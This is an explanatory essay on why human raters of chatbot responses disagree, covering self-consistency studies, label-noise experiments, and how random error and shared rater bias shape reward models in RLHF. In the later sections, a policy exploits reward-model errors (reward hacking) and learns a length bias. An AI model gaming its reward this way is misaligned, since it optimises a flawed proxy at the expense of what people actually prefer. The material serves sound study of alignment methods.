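In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and could not see their earlier choices. Each comparison was between two chatbot answers to one of the person's own past queries, and one of the answers drew on stored facts about that person.

| First choice | Same side three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
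| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

If all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval for the overall rate would be about 57% to 79%. It should be wider because there were only ten participants, and a few who changed their answers unusually often could shift the result.

The 68% may also understate how consistent the participants were. All 75 first choices favoured one side, but participants could answer "about the same" in the second session, and that counted as a failure to repeat the choice. In the study's main data, 18% of judgements were ties. If ties were equally common in the second session, they would account for about 14 of the 24 mismatches, and only about ten choices would have reversed.

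Other features of the task should have made answers more stable. The participants knew what they had wanted from each query, and the researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially. A contractor judging two similar replies to a stranger's request might well be less consistent.

The result matters because, if raters' repeated choices are independent, raters can't on average agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves. The new raters of Anthropic's data agreed with each other about 62% of the time. If they had repeated only 68% of their own choices, most of their disagreement would have come from unstable choices rather than lasting differences. This is only a possibility, since the two studies used different people and tasks, but it is a reason why an overlap set should include some items that the same rater labels twice.

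### Four kinds of response

The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to the answers they had given months earlier, as Ghafouri and colleagues recount. He concluded that many people had no settled opinion and answered anyway. Psychologists later found that people often form a preference while answering, so the wording of a question can affect their answer. For example, people choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate.

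Ghafouri and colleagues apply these findings to RLHF and divide raters' responses into four types, each with its own remedy:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference. Projects should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out. Projects should improve the way they ask and interpret the answer with caution.
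- A measurement artefact comes from confusion, inattention or a faulty task. Projects should fix the task or screen the raters.
- A genuine preference reflects what the rater values. Projects should train on it and take account of differences between people.

To tell these apart, they propose checking whether a rater gives the same answer later, with different wording, with the responses in the opposite order, and on related items. They had data for the first two checks.

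The check over time used pairs of similar prompts in PRISM whose responses the same person had scored. In 136 of 683 such pairs, or 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points. But 71 of those 136 pairs contained different responses, and scoring different responses differently isn't inconsistent, even if the prompt was the same.

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the set to 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were all identical, and these do show unstable scoring. For the prompt "Hello", one person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they selected the cases for inconsistency, the 44 can't show how often people change their scores.

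The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' own view of the content. They called all 18 cases about greetings and similar small talk non-attitudes because they saw no reason to prefer one score to another. Random clicking would produce the same ratings. The researchers reply that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks. This makes general carelessness less likely, but it doesn't show why a rater gave a particular score.

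The check on wording used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared each person's ratings within seven pairs of similar prompts. On the three pairs they judged equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

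Some of the equivalences are debatable. One pair matches a question about how a researcher would find weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them" with a request for detailed steps from someone studying penetration testing. In the other four pairs, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. The 36% headline rate for PluriHarms counts any difference of 15 points or more in all seven pairs, so it includes differences the researchers expected. By the paper's definitions, the detailed breakdown also implies about 368 differences of more than 15 points, but the summary table counts 240.

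Both datasets contain numerical scores, which can change even when a rater's preference between two responses stays the same. A rater might score a response 87 one day and 54 another, but prefer it to the same alternative both times. The 68% from repeated comparisons is more relevant to RLHF, despite the small sample.

### Removing inconsistent raters

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent PluriHarms raters in their position paper, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Raters who were more consistent than average gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the others, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes the combined labels more permissive.

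Removing any raters will change some close votes. If ten people split six to four and five of them are removed at random, the majority will change 26% of the time. The 18.6% therefore needs to be compared with the share of verdicts that would change if the same number of raters were removed at random.

The limits of the scale might explain why consistent raters gave higher scores, which random removal wouldn't. A rater who considers nearly everything dangerous and scores every prompt between 90 and 100 can never score two similar prompts 15 points apart. A rater who uses the middle of the scale can vary by more than that in either direction. Some of the correlation would then come from the scale's upper limit, even if both raters judged equally carefully.

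The finding shows that the combined verdict can depend on which raters a project keeps, but not that removing inconsistent raters improves the verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

### The same people, the same items, another format

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tests whether disagreement comes from the items or from the way a project asks about them. Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 people on a graduate computer science course label 720 items from Anthropic's data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Two people judged each item in two formats at different times. In one, they scored each response from 1 to 5, and in the other, they saw both responses and chose the better one or neither. The researchers converted the scores into preferences to compare the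 formats.

| Comparison | Same verdict | Opposite winners | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, both choosing | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |
| Two people, both scoring | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |
| One person, choosing and scoring | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |

One rater's verdicts in the two formats matched about as often as two raters' verdicts in the same format. One rater picked opposite winners less often than two raters did, so some differences between raters were lasting. But changing the format altered the verdicts almost as much as changing the rater. Psychologists call a similar effect preference reversal, in which people choose A over B but rate B higher.

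Dsouza and Kovatchev also looked at the widest disagreements, where two raters were at least three points apart. These made up about 10% of the scores and 13% of the choices. Only 25% of the items widely disputed in one format were also widely disputed in the other, compared with the 11% to 16% expected if the two sets were unrelated. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous in every format.

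That also counts against settled values as the main cause of the widest disagreements, because the same two people judged each item both times. But part of the change is simpler to explain, because two raters who prefer the same response can still give a response very different scores if one is much stricter than the other. The participants also had similar education and had taken the same one-hour training session, which may have left fewer differences in values to find.

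### Different readings and different values

Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately kept their instructions vague, asking raters to judge "quality" without defining it. Their training examples covered helpfulness, harm and made-up facts. Two careful raters could therefore have been judging different things. Consistency tests can't detect this difference, as with the word "helpful" in the first section. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, or testing whether groups who answer most items alike differ on particular ones.

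Even with clearer instructions, raters can disagree about which principle matters most. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A response can be accurate about the possible causes, refer the user to a doctor, or calm the user's fears. Two raters who accept all three principles may still prefer different responses if one puts accuracy first and the other puts reassurance first. Buyl and colleagues compare this latitude to that of judges, who have to weigh legal principles against each other. They analysed two public datasets of safety preferences and concluded that raters have too much latitude and often use it arbitrarily.

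Two raters may disagree because one puts accuracy first and the other puts reassurance first. If the instructions put accuracy first, the second rater has misread or ignored them, and the disagreement is about instructions. If the instructions don't rank the two, each rater has to decide which matters more, so the disagreement is about values and each label reflects the values of the rater who gave it.

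Discussion can help to separate the two. Stiennon and colleagues' researchers agreed about 95% of the time on summaries they had discussed, which suggests that most of their earlier disagreements came from oversights or different readings, though some people may have given way to a more confident colleague. Ziegler and colleagues proposed that, instead of choosing the best of several flawed summaries, raters could describe a problem with one summary or suggest a correction. Two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both problems are real.

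### Changes in a rater's state

A rater's mood or fatigue could also affect the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who work under prolonged stress may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. This would push many labels in the same direction, unlike random error.

In one illustration, 20% of labels come from raters in a changed state, who are 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of response. This raises the overall preference for that kind of response by 3 points, and collecting more labels doesn't reduce the shift. Shared working conditions would also make the labels less informative. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and labels within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the raters provide only as much information as 48 independent raters.

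Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no measurements of raters and chose these numbers for illustration. Their evidence for severe strain comes mainly from content moderation, where people view violent and abusive material, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about preference work. They plan a pilot with 200 prompts and three versions of an open model, but it would test only whether their measures of emotional style work. Their most direct prediction is that raters' preference for unconditional support grows with exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires either records that companies keep private or a controlled experiment.

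A project with access to its raters could start more simply, by showing them some comparisons both early and late in a shift. Agreement between raters would be a poor test of strain, because people under the same strain may agree as often as before.

### Disagreement as information and as noise

Research on diverging preferences and pluralistic alignment, the effort to make AI systems reflect more than one set of values, treats some disagreement as information worth keeping. Among the studies Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite, Sap and colleagues found that people's beliefs and identities affect which texts they label as toxic. Davani and colleagues, also cited there, found that models trained to preserve individual raters' perspectives can do better on subjective tasks than models trained on majority labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues, cited by Dsouza and Kovatchev, argue that combining everyone's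 preferences favours the majority and ignores the minority.

Ghafouri and colleagues object that these methods assume each label expresses a preference. A model can't be personalised to someone who scores the same greeting 10, 50 and 100, because those scores show no stable preference to learn. On this view, a project that preserves every disagreement will keep many labels that came from inattention or guesswork, and may present them as diversity.

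For ordinary requests, the evidence above favors noise as the main explanation for disagreement. Raters often reversed their own choices, and one person's verdicts in two formats agreed not much more than two people's verdicts did. But the samples were small or fairly uniform, and none of these studies compared people with strongly opposed values on the questions that divide them. The balance could be quite different for political or religious questions.

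Unstable choices can contain information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be reasonable. They are concerned about answers that reflect no preference, and about choices that vary with the wording or the order of the responses.

Collecting more labels averages out raters' random changes of mind, but it only measures a lasting split between raters more precisely. To represent that split, a project has to record who gave each label. If it has only one label per item and no repeats, it can't tell whether disagreement comes from random changes of mind or a lasting split.

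### Agreement on a shortcut

High agreement can be just as hard to interpret. One example is the summarisation model that Ziegler and colleagues trained with 60,000 labels, which copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles.

In comparisons decided by a majority of three, raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. If each rater independently preferred the model's summary with the same probability, a 96% majority preference would mean that two raters agree about 79% of the time. That is higher than any raw agreement figure in the previous section's main table, but the comparison also made the researchers doubt what their raters were judging.

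The copied summaries were more often accurate. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model, 26 and 29 of the copying model's were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. Raters who preferred the copied summaries may just have been following their instructions on accuracy.

Ziegler and colleagues thought this couldn't be the whole explanation, because raters also strongly preferred the first three sentences of a text to a human-written summary. They inferred, but did not observe, that some raters mainly checked for copied text. A human-written summary may also have lost because it included a detail that wasn't in the text, which the instructions told raters to mark down.

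De Langis and colleagues observed that raters skipped more words towards the end of a response, especially in the response they went on to reject, and often chose before they had finished reading. Raters who skipped less were no more likely to agree. Several raters could therefore miss a false claim in the last sentence of a response and still give the same label.

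## How label error affects the reward model

A simple model turns an agreement figure into an error rate. Suppose that every pair of responses has a right answer and that each rater independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

With chance agreement at 1/2, the chance-corrected coefficient is

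kappa = (1 − 2e)²

The square root of kappa is therefore 1 − 2e, from which we can calculate the share of correct labels, 1 − e. A majority of three raters is wrong only when at least two of them err.

| Agreement | Kappa | Single labels correct | Majority of three correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0.24 | 74% | 84% |
| 72% | 0.44 | 83% | 92% |
| 77% | 0.54 | 87% | 95% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 95% | 99% |

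If two raters agree 72% of the time, the majority label from three raters should match a fourth rater's label 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found a similar increase in practice, where taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

The model doesn't account for some pairs being harder to judge than others. If the 72% agreement comes from a mix of obvious pairs and pairs on which raters choose at random, like the mix in the section on changing raters, only 72% of the labels are correct, and a majority vote doesn't raise that share. As long as raters are right at least half of the time on every pair, 72% agreement is consistent with any accuracy between 72% and 83%. The rise to 77% suggests that the raters in the summary project were near the top of that range.

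Shared bias distorts the estimate more. Suppose a common shortcut leads every rater to the wrong answer on 10% of pairs, and errors on the other pairs are independent. If overall agreement is 72%, only 73% of labels are correct, and a majority vote of three raters raises that to 81%, compared with 92% if all errors were independent. This model, like the Dawid-Skene model, treats minority tastes as errors.

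### Three labels on one pair, or one on each of three

A project that can collect three more labels can put all three on one pair or one on each of three pairs. If a is the share of correct labels, the number of labels needed to detect a given difference in quality grows roughly as 1/(2a − 1)². Each label therefore provides information roughly in proportion to (2a − 1)², which equals kappa in this model.

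- One label on each of three pairs gives 3 × 0.44, or about 1.3 units.
- A majority label on one pair gives (2 × 0.92 − 1)², or about 0.7 units.

Recording whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1 adds only about 0.03 units to the second figure. Single labels do better than majority votes of three raters at every error rate, by a factor of 1.3 when raters are barely better than chance and 3 when they are almost always right.

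Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the training data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. If they had used the same 64,832 labels to label a third as many comparisons three times each, the cleaner labels would have been as useful as about 35,000 comparisons labeled once. That is nearly one doubling less data, so the reward model would have been about one percentage point less accurate.

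The calculation leaves out the cost of preparing new pairs, which is almost zero when a policy writes the responses and users supply the prompts. If experts have to write the prompts, and preparing a pair costs more than about twice as much as labelling it, the money is better spent on repeated labels for the same pairs. Repeated labels are also worth paying for in test sets, where label errors distort the score, and for checking raters.

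For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues chose the expensive option of collecting repeated labels and using specialist raters for science, code and languages other than English. Their best reward model scored 82.4% on the RM-Bench test, about ten points above earlier models. The raters' expertise and the 70-billion-parameter model it was trained from also contributed, so we can't tell from the score whether single labels on more pairs would have done better.

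### Whether to remove doubtful labels

Raters on the summary project marked their confidence on a nine-point scale. For each rater, the researchers found the confidence level above which they expected 80% of the rater's labels to match the researchers' own. Labels below that level improved the reward model less than the others did, but leaving them out made it worse. Leaving out the raters with poor agreement didn't help either.

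Ordinary training gives every label the same weight. Under the error model, adding a few weak labels therefore helps if their value of 2a − 1, where a is the fraction of labels that are correct, is more than about half that of the other labels. If the other labels are 83% correct, the weak ones must be more than about 67% correct. The least proficient raters matched the researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, but the researchers also made errors on those. After accounting for the researchers' errors, the raters were right about 77% of the time, which suggests that even their labels were worth keeping.

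A filter can do better if it picks out individual labels that are probably wrong. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) flipped some of the labels in three public datasets. Their filter, SelectiveRM, leaves out a fixed share of the labels, those that conflict most with the labels of similar responses. They then used the reward models to train policies. On HarmBench, which tests whether a model resists harmful requests, a policy based on Qwen2.5-7B got a safety score of 0.745 with the filter and 0.727 without it. On a second safety test, the scores were 0.268 and 0.217.

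This is consistent with the earlier finding, because a low-confidence label is still right more often than not, while a label that conflicts with its neighbours may well be wrong. But artificial flips are easier to spot than real errors. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method could fail when errors follow a consistent pattern, since the neighbours would be wrong too. The method could also discard the labels of people with minority tastes.

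Automatic flags don't reliably show how many labels are wrong. In the same study, a program called Cleanlab flagged 39% of the samples from Anthropic's data and 3.6% of those from the original HelpSteer. Under the error model, the 62% agreement on Anthropic's data implies that about 25% of its labels are wrong. The study scores each response separately, so a good response that lost to a better one can look mislabelled.

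*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also suggests filtering out ambiguous pairs, because simulated reward models did worse as label noise increased. But filtering shrinks the dataset, and this result doesn't show that a smaller clean dataset is better than a larger one that includes the noisy pairs.

### Experiments with added noise

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replaced some of the grades in HelpSteer2-Preference with random ones and trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model on the altered data. A random grade often favours the right response by chance, so fewer than half of the replacements reversed the winner.

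| Grades replaced | Winners reversed, approximately | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

In the last row, another 43% of winners remain winners by chance and the rest become ties, so the labels contain no information. With half of the grades replaced, the reward model scored 8.6 points lower on one test and 2.5 points lower on the other.

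Small differences in these scores mean little. The model trained on entirely random grades still got 66.8% on RewardBench's reasoning questions. Wang and colleagues point out that the correct and incorrect answers to that test's mathematics problems use different formats, so a model that happens to score one format higher can gain many points even if its scores don't depend on whether the mathematics is correct.

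Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic noise, moving grades one step up or down at random. The reward model still scored 84.6% on RewardBench when they moved every grade. But upward and downward moves were equally likely, and a one-step move can't reverse which response is preferred, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a bias that raters share.

Other experiments measured the trained policy. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) flipped labels at random, then trained a policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. If a share f of labels is flipped, each label keeps (1 − 2f)² of its information. The third column below shows how many times the dataset would have to be halved to lose the same amount of information.

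| Labels flipped | Information left | Equivalent halvings | Win rate, Anthropic's data | Win rate, UFB dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 84.5% | 60.3% |
| 20% | 36% | 1.5 | 81.8% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 16% | 2.6 | 81.5% | 57.0% |
| 40% | 4% | 4.6 | 79.6% | 55.5% |
| 45% | 1% | 6.6 | – | – |
| 50% | 0% | no limit | – | – |

Flipping 40% of the labels removed 96% of the information but lowered the win rates by only about five points. Returns to extra data diminish quickly, so losing most of a large dataset can do surprisingly little harm. A 96% loss is equivalent to halving the dataset about 4.6 times. In the summary project, each doubling of the data raised reward-model accuracy by 1.1 points, so 4.6 halvings would lower it by about five points. This match may be luck, because reward-model accuracy and win rates are different measures.

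The number of halvings rises steeply as the share of flipped labels approaches 50%, and *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that the damage to performance does too. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained policy won more than half of its comparisons at 45% noise but fewer than half at 50%, so training on random labels was harmful.

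*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested how label noise and the amount of data interact. A 70-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human raters, so the researchers knew the true reward of every response. They trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. In one version, labels followed the Bradley-Terry formula, which made 33.6% of them differ from the true preference.

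With or without noise, the true reward of the chosen responses grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, halving the comparisons from 300,000 to 150,000 would lose about a tenth of the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000. The noisy results fitted the curve slightly less well, and Aouad and colleagues suspect that more comparisons are needed before the noise averages out. Bradley-Terry errors fall mostly on close pairs, where choosing the wrong response loses little reward, so uniform flips would probably do more harm.

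A reward model's design can offset some of the label noise. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that bases each score on a small number of features. With 40% of labels flipped, it did about as well as a standard reward model with 10–20% flipped.

### Why shared bias is worse than random error

Random flips don't change which response wins on average. If a share p of careful labels favours response A and a share f of all labels is flipped, the share favouring A becomes

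f + (1 − 2f) · p

If a fraction f of labels is flipped at random, a response that raters prefer with probability p is labelled as preferred with probability p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f. When f is below one half, this probability stays above one half whenever p does, but the gap between the reward model's scores shrinks. With 20% of labels flipped, a true gap of 1.5 becomes about 0.8, so the policy moves less under the same KL penalty β. More labels make the ranking more certain, and a smaller β can make up for the shrinkage.

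A shared bias changes the ranking. In the second section's example, one rater who labelled many comparisons preferred longer answers, so longer answers won 52% of comparisons overall. If two answers are otherwise equal, the reward model learns to score the longer one higher by log(0.52/0.48), or about 0.08. Collecting more labels from the same raters makes the estimate of that gap more precise but doesn't remove it.

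Training the policy then amplifies it. The policy that maximizes the reward minus the penalty is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05 for their main policies. With that β, a reward gap of 0.08 in favor of the longer answer would, at the optimum, multiply its probability relative to the shorter one by exp(0.08/0.05), or about five. Training usually stops short of the optimum. It also amplifies real differences in quality in the same way, but a habit barely visible in the labels can become obvious in the policy's writing.

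Their reward model favoured longer summaries. When people made small edits that improved summaries, the reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, close to the human evaluators' 84.1%. When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the evaluators. The trained policies also wrote longer summaries, and after adjusting for length, people preferred them to the original posters' summaries about five percentage points less often. Some of the extra length was probably useful, since longer summaries can cover more of the post.

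Duan and colleagues found a similar pattern on test questions where the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted. The standard model's scores had a correlation of 0.488 with length, compared with 0.123 for their own design. More data didn't necessarily correct the standard model's other mistakes. Increasing its training set from 40,000 to 400,000 comparisons raised its accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions from 59.9% to 73.8%. On a set of deliberately tricky chat questions, however, accuracy rose only from 37.3% to 38.0%. Random guessing would get 50%, so the model had learned something that led it to favor the worse response. It had only two billion parameters, and a larger model might have learned more from the extra data.

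An error rate above 50% is a sign of systematic error, because random mistakes can't make labels worse than chance on average. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), human labels for two datasets of a simulated robot hand handling a pen contradicted the task's true reward 60% and 55% of the time. The paper treats this as noise, but the labelers may have been judging something the reward function didn't measure, such as how natural the movement looked.

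A policy can also exploit a reward model's random mistakes by finding responses that the reward model overrates. When Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with increasingly weak penalties, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The experiment doesn't separate errors caused by shared bias from errors caused by limited data. Collecting more labels from the same raters should reduce only the errors caused by limited data.

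### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Projects usually test a reward model by counting how often it predicts labels that it hasn't seen. Errors in those labels limit the score. If the reward model is right with probability q, the labels are right with probability a, and their errors are independent, then

measured accuracy = q · a + (1 − q) · (1 − a)

If 83% of the labels are correct, a perfect reward model scores 83% against them, and one as accurate as a single rater scores 72%, which is also the agreement rate between raters. A reward model can exceed that rate by averaging out the errors of many raters.

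On news summaries, the larger reward model in the summary project matched raters' labels 66.5% of the time, while raters matched each other 66.9% of the time. If all pairs were equally difficult, the highest possible match rate with raters' labels would be 79%, and the reward model would be about as accurate as one rater. If some pairs were obvious and raters chose at random on the rest, the highest possible rate would be 66.9%, and the reward model would be nearly perfect on the obvious pairs. The two percentages alone aren't enough to tell which case is true.

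Majority labels raise the maximum accuracy a reward model can score against the labels. Under the simple model, if individual labels are 83% correct, the majority label is 92% correct with three raters and 96% correct with five. Single labels on more pairs are more efficient for comparing two reward models, but repeated labels give a better estimate of how often each model is right. Stiennon and colleagues used a cheaper method, keeping low-confidence labels for training but removing them from the set they used to choose between reward models.

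Neither method removes a bias that the raters share, and such a bias can make a less accurate reward model score higher. In the earlier example, where every rater made the same mistake on 10% of pairs, a reward model that was right on every pair would score 73%, while one that had learned the raters' mistake would score 83%.
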